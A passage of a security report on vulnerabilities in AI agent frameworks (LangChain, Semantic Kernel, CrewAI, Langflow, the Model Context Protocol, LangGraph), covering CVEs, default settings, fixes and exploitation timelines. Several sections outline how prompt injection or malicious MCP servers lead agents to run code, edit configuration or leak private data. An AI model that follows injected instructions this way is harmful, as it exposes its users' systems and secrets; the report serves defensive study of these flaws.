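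The next core flaw was in `load_prompt`, a function that loads saved prompts and that LangChain's developers already knew was risky. Chase's 2023 change had included it because of a flaw in how it handled prompts written as Python files. Two years and eight months later, on 27 March 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026) recorded a different flaw in `load_prompt` and a related function. If an application let outsiders influence a prompt's configuration, they could read a few types of files elsewhere on the host. The flaw's severity score was 7.5.

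Version 1.2.22 of `langchain-core` rejects unsafe file paths by default, though GitHub notes that developers can switch this off for input they trust. LangChain also marked these old, undocumented functions for removal in version 2.0.0. By the time of the fix, LangChain had a newer way to save and load prompts. If that replacement was ready in 2023, removing the old functions then would have been easy to justify, but it is unclear whether it was.

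Another file-path flaw followed within three months. GitLab's *GHSA-gr75-jv2w-4656* (2026), dated 16 June, covers several components, including prompt loaders and a file-search feature for agents, that did not reliably keep file access inside the intended folder. The flaw scored 5.1 (moderate), and LangChain fixed it in version 1.3.9 of the main package. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

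### When the sandbox is missing

PALChain was openly designed to run code, but two flaws in Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft agent framework, were in features that sound much less dangerous. The first was in a filter for searching documents held in memory. As the security company PointGuard AI explains in *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell*, the framework passed text that an attacker could control to a Python function that runs text as code. The second made a function for downloading files to the host available to the model as a tool.

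MITRE's record of the filter flaw (2026), CVE-2026-26030, was public by 19 February and gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Croatia's national response team rates it 9.9 in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) and suggests installing the fix, Python version 1.39.4, and avoiding the in-memory store in production. Microsoft fixed the download flaw, CVE-2026-25592, in version 1.71.0 for its .NET platform. In a test that Microsoft (2026) described in May, a single prompt started a program on the machine running the agent. A careful developer might have sandboxed PALChain after reading its warning, but would have had little reason to sandbox a document search.

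CrewAI, a framework for teams of cooperating agents, did come with a sandbox. Its Code Interpreter tool runs Python in a Docker container. Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata found that the tool switched to a weaker sandbox if it could not reach Docker, according to SecurityWeek's *CrewAI Vulnerabilities Expose Devices to Hacking*. Tenable's *CVE-2026-2287* describes a related flaw in which CrewAI did not properly check whether Docker was still running. An operator could therefore set up Docker correctly and lose its protection if it later crashed. The cyber agencies' warning about systems that check permissions only at start-up also applies to sandboxes.

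The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerabilities, describes four CrewAI flaws in *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (VU#221883). It attributes one to the code tool and three to improper default settings. An attacker who could interact with an agent that had the tool enabled might combine the flaws through prompt injection. The center notified CrewAI on 5 January, and the company's statement is dated 20 May. When Cullen (2026) wrote the note, no complete patch covered all four flaws. He advised users to remove or disable the tool if possible, and otherwise to monitor Docker and prevent the fallback themselves.

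A system "fails open" if it keeps working when a protection is missing, and "fails closed" if it stops. CrewAI's fallback failed open. This design is understandable because it lets a newcomer without Docker try the tool on a laptop. But on a server that takes requests from strangers, the fallback removes the main protection, possibly while nobody is watching.

Cullen's note lists failing closed, or refusing to run code when Docker is unavailable, among the changes to evaluate. The drawback is that an unavailable Docker would interrupt the task with an error message. Developers could still choose to run code without a container through a separate setting, and operators who had installed Docker would no longer be relying on themselves to notice that it had stopped.

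## Langflow: an open default and repeated incomplete fixes

Like CrewAI's sandbox fallback, Langflow's default login setting suited a newcomer's laptop better than a public server. Langflow is an open-source visual builder for agents. Users connect components, such as a model, a search tool and a Python interpreter, into a "flow". The components are written in Python and users can write their own, so running code is a normal part of using Langflow. IBM handles reports of vulnerabilities in Langflow.

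### A login that was off by default

When automatic login is on, Langflow doesn't ask for a password and signs anyone who opens the editor into the superuser account, which has full administrative rights. For one person trying out a flow on their own laptop, a password would be inconvenient and add little security. But on a public server, the same setting lets anyone who finds the address read the flows, use the services connected to them and run code.

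Langflow's 2024 documentation described automatic login as the way versions before 0.5 had worked. The developers had since built a proper login but left it off by default. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) notes that the code describes the automatic login setting as being for development environments only. Langflow's *API keys and authentication* tells operators never to expose the software directly to the internet without proper security measures. Like LangChain's advice on sandboxing, these warnings help only the operators who read them.

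### The code check

Langflow can check the code of a custom component before anyone uses it. Before version 1.3.0, this feature accepted requests without a login, and an attacker could use it to run code on the server. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) dates the public record of the flaw to 7 April 2025 and gives it a severity score of 9.8. CISA added it to the KEV catalog on 5 May as a "missing authentication" vulnerability and gave US federal agencies until 26 May to apply the fix or stop using the product.

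Version 1.3.0 closed the flaw by requiring a login for the code check. But with automatic login on, Langflow gave any caller a superuser token, a credential that marks later requests as coming from a signed-in user. An attacker could therefore get a token and use it to reach the code check again. IBM (2026) published this combination as CVE-2026-9198 on 2 July 2026, almost 15 months after the first disclosure. It affected default installations of every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0.

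IBM described the automatic login half separately, as CVE-2026-9103, in *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026). The superuser tokens issued by automatic login lasted 365 days. Langflow's default settings also let other websites send it requests with a user's credentials, so a malicious web page might have been able to steal a token from a visitor's browser. This weakens the case for automatic login even on a developer's laptop, where the developer may also browse the web.

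IBM told users to install version 1.10.1 for both flaws. An earlier release, version 1.5.0, had also repaired automatic login. In July 2025, the Langflow contributor mendonk (2025) updated a security notice to tell people who used the default that they needed version 1.5.0 because earlier versions had an authentication bypass. Neither release turned automatic login off by default.

Langflow's automatic login default also made other flaws worse. Its Python interpreter component was supposed to let programs use only approved modules, initially just the maths module. But it left Python's built-in functions available, so the list restricted very little. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* explains that automatic login made this flaw exploitable without an account.

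### Public flows

By design, Langflow lets an owner share a flow through a link so that visitors can run it without signing in. Visitors only need to run the flow as its owner saved it, but Langflow also accepted new code from them and ran it on the server without a sandbox. This flaw, CVE-2026-33017, became public on 17 March 2026 with a severity score of 9.3.

Sysdig, a security company, recorded the first attacks on its honeypots (decoy servers) about 20 hours after disclosure. According to SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026), an attacker first extracted sensitive data shortly before the 25-hour mark. Nobody had published working attack code, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours* reports that the attackers worked from the advisory's description alone.

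Sysdig's honeypots recorded attacks from six IP addresses in 48 hours. Sysdig believes the first four probably belonged to one operator, so there may have been only three attackers. Honeypot data can show how quickly attackers start looking for targets, but not how many real servers they broke into.

Operators who needed to respond that quickly had no finished release to install. BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* advised them to install a development build, 1.9.0.dev8, and turn off automatic login. It advised those who could not update to restrict access to the vulnerable feature and put Langflow behind a separate login. The finished version, 1.9.0, came out on 14 April, 28 days after disclosure and after CISA's deadline for federal agencies. To meet that deadline, an agency that only installs finished releases would have had to isolate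 its server or switch it off.

Public flows still had security flaws after version 1.9.0. Averlon's *CVE-2026-48519* describes another flaw that let visitors supply their own code, with a score of 9.7 and a fix in version 1.9.2. In August, IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* reported a problem with file paths in the same feature. A safer login default would not have been enough to fix public flows, because they are meant for people without accounts. The developers needed to decide which parts of a visitor's request the server should accept and reject the rest.

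### Servers with automatic login turned off

Some operators followed the advice and turned automatic login off, but this did not always protect them. While it was on, Langflow created a superuser account with the same password on every installation. Langflow was supposed to remove this account when an operator switched to normal logins. *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, an entry in the security company Horizon3.ai's documentation, explains that the removal failed if anyone had already used automatic login. An attacker could then look up the password and log in as the superuser.

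Horizon3.ai found the problem in version 1.10.1 and earlier. On 14 July, IBM (2026) reported what appears to be the same flaw and gave 1.10.2 as the fix. Twelve days earlier, it had recommended 1.10.1 for the automatic login flaws.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langflow-Base package* describes another flaw that appeared only with automatic login off. Any signed-in user could read, change or delete anyone else's flows, including access keys stored in them as plain text. Langflow looked up flows differently depending on the login setting, and the lookup used with automatic login off never checked who owned the flow. The developers probably missed this because they mostly worked with automatic login on, where there is a single user and ownership hardly matters, and tested the safer setting less.

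Two more fixes in August 2026 were incomplete. In one configuration of the feature that offers flows as tools through the Model Context Protocol, Langflow treated callers without credentials as the superuser because the authentication code did not account for its own default value. IBM called this "an incomplete fix of a prior remediation". Langflow also enforced a setting that reserved custom code for administrators on one route but not on another. IBM (2026) fixed this gap in version 1.11.3.

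### The October bulletin and the new default

On 28 October 2026 IBM disclosed four more Langflow flaws, two of which scored 9.8 for severity and could be exploited without an account. CVE-2026-93680 let attackers bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 let them run code. Both affected every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. IBM described one of the four as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control" but, in The Hacker News' account, did not say which. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, thinks it is one of the two critical flaws, and the authentication bypass seems the most likely.

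IBM offered no workaround, and the only fix was version 1.13.0, released on 22 October. Operators who updated to it promptly were safe before IBM published the details. Version 1.12.8, released the same day, still contained the flaws, so operators who chose it because a smaller update seemed less likely to break anything remained exposed.

Version 1.13.0 also finally turned automatic login off by default in Langflow's official packages. The delay made the change disruptive for existing users, as a similar delay had with macros in Office. Some users' flows belonged to an account whose password Langflow had generated and never shown them, so they could not sign in after the update. To get back in, they have to turn automatic login on again temporarily and set a new password. Anyone installing Langflow for the first time only has to choose a password.

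The new default does not override an existing configuration that explicitly turns automatic login on. Turning the feature off also does not cancel sessions or access keys that Langflow has already issued. A 365-day token that an attacker obtained on 1 July 2026 could work until July 2027 unless the operator changes the key Langflow uses to sign tokens. Langflow's 1.13 documentation still lists the permissive settings for requests from other websites as the default.

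Langflow 1.13 added an audit log that records who tried to change a flow or project and what happened. The log would help an operator spot a misused account, but it is off by default.

On 3 December IBM disclosed another flaw affecting version 1.13.0. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) describes it as a collision between the storage areas for users and for flows, which could let a signed-in attacker read or alter data without authorization. Version 1.13.1 separates the two areas. Like the missing ownership check, this flaw is a failure to keep users' data separate. More people depend on that separation now that official packages are set up for real accounts.

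### Attackers, deadlines and updates

The table shows the time from disclosure to the first public evidence of exploitation. A KEV date is the latest that exploitation could have started, since attacks come before the listing.

| Flaw | Disclosed | First evidence of exploitation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 7 April 2025 | KEV listing, 5 May 2025 | 28 days at most |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | Sysdig's honeypots, 18 March 2026 | About 20 hours |
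| CVE-2026-9198 | 2 July 2026 | KEV listing, 4 August 2026 | 33 days at most |

The federal deadline came 49 days after disclosure for the first flaw and less than 28 days after disclosure for CVE-2026-33017. Even the shorter deadline fell well after the attacks Sysdig saw had begun.

Private companies and individuals running Langflow have no such deadline. Veracode found a half-life of 358 days for flaws in third-party components, which gives a rough idea of how quickly they might update. If people fixed flaws at a steady rate, the share still open after t days would be 2^(−t/358), or about 95% after 28 days and 91% after 49. Operators probably fix a critical flaw faster than that once attacks make the news, and Veracode measured its own customers' applications rather than Langflow servers. But even if operators updated ten times as fast, 58% of servers would still be exposed after 28 days.

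Attackers also keep using old flaws. Intruder's page on CVE-2025-3248 collects social media posts from November 2026, 19 months after disclosure, about an attacker who used the flaw against a decoy to look for access keys for AI services.

The KEV catalog also omits some exploited flaws. By 30 October 2026, CISA had listed six Langflow flaws, most recently CVE-2026-9198. CVE-2026-0768 was apparently not among them, although *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) had reported on 1 September that attackers were using it to run code without an account.

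Another flaw, CVE-2026-33497, was missing from the catalog in late August. It was in the feature that serves profile pictures, and it let outsiders read other files on the server, including the key that signs Langflow's login tokens. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports that 275 addresses sent requests matching the flaw between 19 and 31 August. That figure counts apparent attackers and doesn't show how many vulnerable servers they found.

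Version 1.7.1 fixed CVE-2026-33497, and the developers strengthened the same feature again in 1.9.0. Updating stops attackers from reading the key, but any who already have it can keep making valid tokens. CrowdSec therefore tells operators to update first and then replace the key.

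## Model Context Protocol: a tool standard that gained authorization later

One of Langflow's incomplete fixes was in a feature that offers flows as tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic launched MCP on 25 November 2024. Before that, a developer might have had to write five separate connections for five applications to use the same service. With MCP, the developer writes one program for the service, called a server, and any application with an MCP client can use it.

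MCP spread quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), four times as many as at the start of the year. Developers use the ready-made code in SDKs to build clients and servers, so a weakness in that code can reach a very large number of products.

### Local and remote servers

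MCP standardizes the messages between client and server. The client requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs. When the model calls a tool, the client passes the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. The server's developer decides what the tool does and which credentials it uses.

A local server is a program that the client starts on the same computer. The two exchange messages through the program's standard input and output (stdio). A local server might let the office assistant from the earlier example search for invoices on the employee's laptop, normally with the employee's own access to files. A login would add little because nobody else can reach the connection over the network. The main danger is that the client starts a malicious program.

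A remote server runs on a different machine from the client, which reaches it over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The accounts department might run one for its payment system. That server must check who is calling and what they may do, and the client must check that it is sending its credentials to the right place.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now oversees MCP, the protocol was originally designed to connect a single application, such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop, to a local server. That helps explain why MCP launched without authorization. But the first version also supported HTTP connections, so developers could build remote servers from the start, and they had to devise their own login checks for them.

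### Five versions

Each MCP version has a date as its name. The table shows the main additions.

| Version | Features | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | Tools, data sources and stored prompts, over local or HTTP connections | No authorization framework |
| 2025-03-26 | More flexible HTTP connections, batched requests, audio | Authorization framework, labels for read-only and destructive tools |
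| 2025-06-18 | Server requests for information from the user, structured results | Access tokens tied to one server, a page of security guidance |
| 2025-11-25 | Experimental long-running tasks, tool use when a server calls the client's model | Permissions requested in stages, a new way to identify clients |
| 2026-07-28 | Requests that need no session, cached lists, interactive interfaces | Checks on who issued an authorization, a ban on unprompted server requests |

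The authorization framework added to MCP in March 2025 uses OAuth 2.1, a standard way to give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The user signs in with an authorization server, which issues a token that the application presents with each request. The framework came 121 days after MCP's launch, and that is the protection lag for remote servers. The delay matters much less for local servers, because authorization would have done little to protect them.

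The lag was far shorter than the 27 years Office took to block macros by default, but it covers only the time taken to publish a standard. Developers then had to add authorization to SDKs and servers. Dhamsania (2026) warned in November, in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, that any server built in MCP's first year probably relies on assumptions that later versions dropped.

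The first version of MCP's authorization framework could let a malicious server obtain a token meant for another service. The June 2025 version therefore made clients name the server they want a token for, so that the authorization server can restrict the token to that server. In November, MCP added a way for clients to request permissions as they need them. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes an earlier case in which GitHub's MCP server received blanket access to a user's code repositories, which let malicious tools copy private material into public ones.

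The lag was longer for elicitation, the feature that lets a server ask the user for information. When MCP introduced it in June 2025, the protocol recommended, but did not require, that servers send these questions only while handling a client request. The July 2026 version, released 405 days later, made this a requirement, which bars servers from sending users unprompted questions.

The July version also addresses "mix-up" attacks, in which a client confuses one authorization server with another. MCP clients are unusually exposed to these attacks because each may deal with many servers. Clients must now check the issuer named in an authorization response, but only if the response names one. According to Model Context Protocol's changelog, authorization servers "should" include the issuer, but they don't have to. The project expects a future version to require clients to reject responses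 without one.

### Optional authorization and new risks

The NSA concluded in May 2026 that MCP's spread had "outpaced the development of its security model", and compared it to early web protocols. Authorization was still optional, many developers left out authentication, and MCP did not require tokens to expire. In December, *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) reported that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication, though some may be public on purpose.

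SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) says the July version makes OAuth 2.1 mandatory, but the changelog contains no such requirement.

According to the same SC Media article, the internet company Akamai warns that the July version removes some old risks and adds new ones. Earlier versions could keep a session on the server to link a client's requests. The new version drops these sessions, so any copy of a server can handle any request, which makes large services easier to run. A server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the client a reference to send back later. Akamai is concerned that an attacker could alter what the client holds and reach someone else's data. Developers can prevent this by checking who owns the basket on every request, the kind of check that Langflow's developers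 left out. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues more generally that the new version moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems they run.

The Model Context Protocol project (2026) presents the same change as an improvement, because the model can read the reference and pass it between tools. This may well make agents more capable, but a reference can also end up wherever the model puts it, so a server should never treat possession of one as proof of identity.

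Logging has changed in a similar way. The NSA found that MCP left audit requirements to developers, and that many recorded little or nothing. The July version marks MCP's own logging feature for removal and points developers to OpenTelemetry, a widely used monitoring standard. It also standardizes the names of the fields that monitoring tools use to follow a request, so an operator can trace a tool call from the application through the server to the systems behind it. This could greatly improve oversight, but only where developers choose to record these traces.

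### Consent before a local installation

Authorization does not protect a user who starts a malicious program on their own computer. By mid-2025, some clients let people install a local server with one click, which could run a command the user never saw. Delimarsky (2025) proposed a rule against this on 22 July in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, better known as SEP-1024. A Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) is the project's format for suggesting changes.

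Under SEP-1024, a client that offers one-click installation must show the full command, including every argument, and warn that running it may be dangerous. It may run the command only after the user approves. The code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had such dialogs before the standard required them, and the rule was aimed at developers who had not added them.

Delimarsky acknowledges that users may still approve a malicious command, and that a skilled attacker can make one look legitimate. Microsoft removed the approval button for Office macros, but MCP clients can't easily do the same because the purpose of installing a local server is to run a program. Delimarsky recommends sandboxes and digital signatures as further protections, but SEP-1024 does not require them.

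A user who consents to a command also learns little about what the server will do later. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers built a server that looked harmless at installation and changed its instructions after the user started using it. The server then used the MCP client to obtain the user's WhatsApp messages from a separate, trusted server.

### The dispute over starting local servers

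In April 2026 OX Security published *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, which criticised how the official SDKs start a local server. The SDKs run whatever command the configuration contains, without checking that it launches an MCP server. This does little harm when developers write the configuration themselves, but OX found applications that let outsiders influence it and so execute code remotely on the host.

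OX calls this a design flaw in MCP and repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the SDKs, but Anthropic declined. According to OX, Anthropic considers the design a secure default and expects developers to check their inputs. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic's only on-the-record comment was the word "expected".

The headline figures are OX's own estimates and do not count compromised systems. A download does not mean that an application lets strangers change its configuration. OX provided better evidence by running commands on six live platforms in tests and by reporting vulnerabilities in individual products.

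| Product | CVE | Severity | Status when OX published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Critical | Reported |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Critical | Patched |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Critical | Reported |
| Fay Framework | CVE-2026-30618 | Critical | Reported |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Critical | Patched |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Critical | Reported |
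| Jaaz | CVE-2026-33224 | Critical | Reported |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | High | Warning |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Critical | Reported |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Critical | Patched |

OX gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same identifier, which is probably a mistake. Only three of the ten products had a patch. An attacker needed no login for at least four of the ten.

The Model Context Protocol project's security policy explains Anthropic's position. A local server can already run any code that its user could, so the SDK is not designed to protect the client from it. The policy states that the local connection "is not a sandbox" and that operators who want to isolate a server must do so themselves.

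Ben Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, made the strongest case for that side in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (2026). He accepts that OX's research is sound and that the products had real bugs. But he points out that package managers, code editors and build tools have run commands from configuration files for years, and nobody calls that ability a vulnerability. In his view, the flaw appears only when outside input crosses a trust boundary and reaches the command, which would make whoever let the input through responsible.

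OX's best answer is that one change to the SDKs could have protected all the affected products. OX made more than 30 separate disclosures, and each product needed its own fix. When so many teams misuse the same function, it is fair to conclude that the function is too easy to misuse, even if each team is also at fault.

The remedy is less clear. OX suggests that the SDKs accept only commands on an allowlist, or start only servers declared in a manifest. But the Upsonic flaw in OX's own table bypasses an allowlist, which gives little protection if one of the approved programs can run arbitrary code. An allowlist would also break some legitimate servers, since developers start them in many different ways.

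Hirschberg concedes that agents have changed the problem. Older tools assume that a person reads a configuration file before anything runs. After a prompt injection, an agent can edit that file, and OX says its attack on the code editor Windsurf needed no action from the user. Hirschberg suggests tying each approval to the file's exact contents, so that any edit requires a new approval. He wants this for developer tools in general, because he does not see the weakness as specific to MCP.

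His proposal and SEP-1024's consent dialog both suit a developer's own computer better than a hosted application, where the person who sees the request may be the attacker. Developers of hosted applications have to keep outsiders away from the configuration, and a safer SDK default would protect against some of their failures. Anthropic is right that local servers need something to run a command, but an SDK could still restrict commands until a developer deliberately loosens the setting. The July 2026 changelog lists no such restriction.

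### Security sections and votes

The Model Context Protocol project introduced Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs) in July 2025, about eight months after the protocol's launch. Its current rules require each SEP to have a "Security Implications" section, even if the author says there are none. An author could meet this rule with a single sentence, as many authors of internet standards once did under a similar rule.

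Other steps make that harder. A proposal needs a sponsor, usually one of the project's working groups, and a working prototype that reviewers can run. The core maintainers then hold a recorded vote over seven days. More than half of all core maintainers must vote in favour, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If the proposal changes materially during the vote, it goes back to review. The project also has a Security Interest Group, which examines threats and security-related proposals, but the published acceptance steps do not include its approval.

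### What a conformance test can check

Since 2026, SEP-2484 has also required many proposals to have a conformance test, which checks whether software behaves as the standard specifies. The Model Context Protocol project explains that SDK maintainers had been turning English prose into code and hoping that everyone read it the same way. Tests arrived late, if at all, and sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant SDKs behaved differently.

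Under SEP-2484, a proposal that changes the protocol's visible behavior cannot become final until it has a test. Its sponsor must confirm that a separate file lists every "must" and "should" in the proposal and links each to a check or to a reason it isn't tested. The test must also pass on a sample implementation. For example, a test of the issuer rule could send a client a response with the wrong issuer and check that the client refuses to continue. Violating a "must" counts as a failure, while violating a "should" only produces a warning.

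This release gate is useful for authorization, where a small difference between two SDKs can create a vulnerability. The project also rates official SDKs by their pass rate, requiring 100% for the top tier and 80% for the second.

A perfect score is limited evidence of security because the tests cover only behaviour that another program can observe, such as messages, error codes and redirects. They cannot check whether an SDK stores passwords safely or whether a tool's description contains a prompt injection. SEP-2484 exempts general security advice and rules about what a client displays to its user, which would include SEP-1024's consent dialog. It also doesn't apply to proposals that were already final. Because authorization is optional, a remote server that gives everyone access can still comply with MCP.

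SEP-2484 requires no security tests beyond those for the rules a proposal already contains. If the author overlooks a threat, the tests probably won't cover it either. The "Security Implications" section and the reviewers are supposed to catch such omissions.

### Extensions and deprecation

The project now encourages developers to try new ideas as extensions, which work only if both client and server declare support for them. The tasks feature, designed for long-running jobs, shows why. MCP added it to the core standard as an experiment in November 2025, but real use exposed enough problems that the project redesigned it as an extension eight months later. Anyone who had built on the first design had to rewrite their code. The project also removed the function that listed existing tasks, because it had no safe way to limit that function once sessions were gone.

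MCP Apps, another extension in the July version, lets a server supply an interactive page for the client to display. It had protections from its first official release. The client shows the page in a sandbox, can review its template before anything runs, and applies the same consent and audit steps to a click on the page as to any other tool call. In 2024, by contrast, remote connections were released before their protections. Akamai warns that a malicious page could still deceive users or steal their data, but developers who do not trust the feature can leave it out of their clients.

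Extensions may become harder to refuse as they spread, because users will expect popular ones to work. An accepted extension starts in beta and needs a second accepted proposal to become stable, so reviewers can examine it again after people have used it.

The project also gave developers time to prepare for the July version by publishing a release candidate on 21 May, about ten weeks before the final text. The four top-tier SDKs supported the new version, including its new authorization rules, on the day it came out, but servers already in use still had to update.

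Under a new deprecation policy, a feature must remain in MCP for at least twelve months after its removal is announced. Developers have less reason to put off an update if they know their software will keep working, so the policy may help protections spread. But it also keeps older designs available. MCP now discourages the method clients use to register automatically with an authorization server, but still allows it for compatibility. The HTTP connection from the first version, which predates MCP's authorization framework, will remain in the standard until at least July 2027.

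## LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework: flaws in saved agent state

MCP's July 2026 version leaves developers to keep track of state between requests. Agent frameworks already do much of this with checkpoints, which are saved copies of an agent's working state. Researchers have found that LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework could run an attacker's code while loading saved state.

### Why agents save their state

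Suppose the office assistant has matched the supplier's invoice to the order and needs a manager to approve the payment. The manager may not answer until the next day, and the server may restart overnight. Without a checkpoint, the assistant would have to start again and might reach a different answer. Weights & Biases' *The Microsoft Agent Framework* lists crashes, network errors, human approval and scheduled pauses among the reasons for saving state. At set points in the workflow, the framework saves a checkpoint containing undelivered messages, the data that parts of the workflow share, and anything a part has marked for saving.

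Checkpoints also let a developer look through an agent's history to see where it went wrong, or rewind to an earlier step and try again.

To save a checkpoint, the framework has to serialize the objects in the program's memory, as LangChain does with messages and documents. Loading a checkpoint is riskier than saving one. Developers want to save many kinds of object, so a flexible loader will rebuild almost anything, including objects that run code. The loader also tends to treat everything in a checkpoint as the framework's own data, although some of it came from an invoice, a user or the model. Someone who influences what the framework saves in one session may therefore affect what the server does in a later session, possibly another user's. Microsoft tells developers to treat checkpoint storage as a trust boundary, a point where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different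 levels of trust.

### Three flaws in LangGraph

*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), published on 11 June, describes three flaws in how LangGraph saves and retrieves checkpoints. Yarden Porat had earlier found CrewAI's sandbox fallback while at Cyata, which the security company Check Point has since acquired.

Two of the flaws are database injections, the class that includes SQL injection. The third is unsafe deserialization, in which the framework rebuilds objects from saved data without adequately restricting what those objects can do.

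| Flaw | Where | Class | Fixed version | Fix released | Days after report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | SQLite checkpoint store | Database injection | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 | 10 December 2025 | 21 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Redis checkpoint store | Database injection | `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2 | 20 February 2026 | 93 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Checkpoint loading | Unsafe deserialization | `langgraph` 1.0.10, `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1 | 5 March 2026 | 106 |

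Porat combined the SQLite flaw with the loading flaw to execute code remotely. Check Point warns that on a real server, an attacker could then take the agent's access keys, read its past conversations and customer data, and try to move further into the company's network.

The Hacker News (2026) calls the combination critical but gives the SQLite flaw a severity score of 7.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) scores the loading flaw at 6.8 (medium). CVSS rates each flaw separately, so a company that rushes fixes only for flaws scored 9.0 or above could have left both in place.

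An application was exposed only if its operator ran LangGraph on their own systems with the SQLite or Redis store, and the application let outsiders control the filter for searching an agent's history. LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, uses a PostgreSQL database and was not vulnerable. Porat also found lesser weaknesses in how LangGraph built its PostgreSQL queries and worked with LangChain to correct them.

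Porat reports that LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month, but it is unclear how many applications let outsiders run history searches. Self-hosted LangGraph also has no built-in authentication, so operators of these applications have to add their own login. Check Point advises operators to put LangGraph behind a gateway that checks logins and to keep it off untrusted networks.

Porat credits LangChain with fixing the SQLite flaw quickly, since that fix was enough to break the combination. The same kind of mistake in the Redis store stayed open for another 72 days, and in that time anyone could have read the SQLite fix in LangGraph's public code and looked for similar errors. Many people studied LangGraph's security in late 2025, and other researchers independently found both the SQLite flaw and the loading flaw, so attackers might well have found them too.

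### How serious is unsafe loading on its own?

LangGraph's maintainers took a milder view of the loading flaw, calling it a "post-exploitation / defense-in-depth issue" in their advisory, which GitLab reproduces. An attacker would need write access to the checkpoint store, which in most deployments would already be a serious incident. The maintainers knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments and had no evidence that anyone had done so.

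When they published the CVE in March 2026, the SQLite fix had been available for almost three months. By then, Porat's combination could work only against operators who had not installed the fix.

The maintainers are right that somebody who can rewrite an agent's state can already do harm, for example by marking a payment as approved. But running code on the server is considerably worse because, as they acknowledge, it could expose cloud credentials and other secrets that were never in the checkpoint store. Miggo's *CVE-2026-28277* lists leaked credentials and misuse of administrative access among the ways an attacker might get into the store, and Porat's research showed that a separate flaw can make that access unnecessary. A safe loader would also limit the damage from the next such flaw.

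LangGraph now offers an allowlist for loading checkpoints in MessagePack, the compact format it normally uses. But Miggo describes the allowlist as a strict mode that operators turn on through a setting, so upgrading alone does not give full protection.

The maintainers had fixed a similar flaw a few months earlier by choosing a safer default. OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), published on 5 November 2025, covers CVE-2025-64439, a high-severity flaw in how LangGraph loaded JSON checkpoints. LangGraph fell back to JSON when it could not save something in MessagePack, its main format. The fix removed the automatic fallback and added an allowlist that, according to Miggo's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5*, is empty by default. Two weeks later, Porat reported the flaw in MessagePack loading.

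The defaults probably differ because of how many existing users each change would affect. Few applications would have depended on the fallback, but many are likely to have saved custom object types in MessagePack, and an empty allowlist would stop those checkpoints from loading.

Even so, JSON loading needed another fix in 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* describes a flaw in the default loader for all of LangGraph's own checkpoint stores, including PostgreSQL. TuxCare's *CVE-2026-48775* has the same description, so the two records probably cover one flaw. As in the MessagePack case, an attacker needed write access to the store. The developers fixed the flaw by removing loader features that LangGraph had stopped using for new checkpoints when it moved to MessagePack, but had apparently kept for old ones. Developers cannot easily clear this kind of security debt, because somebody may still have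 data that needs the risky loader.

### Old flaws in six frameworks

Porat and his Check Point colleague Shahar Tal gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026 about eleven flaws in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, Microsoft Agent Framework, AutoGen (another Microsoft framework) and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). Forkast (2026) gives the talk's title as *No Tools Required*.

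Most of the flaws belonged to classes that security engineers have known for decades, according to *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026), which draws on The Register's report of the talk. They included unsafe deserialization; path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder; server-side request forgery, which makes a server send requests on an attacker's behalf; and use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

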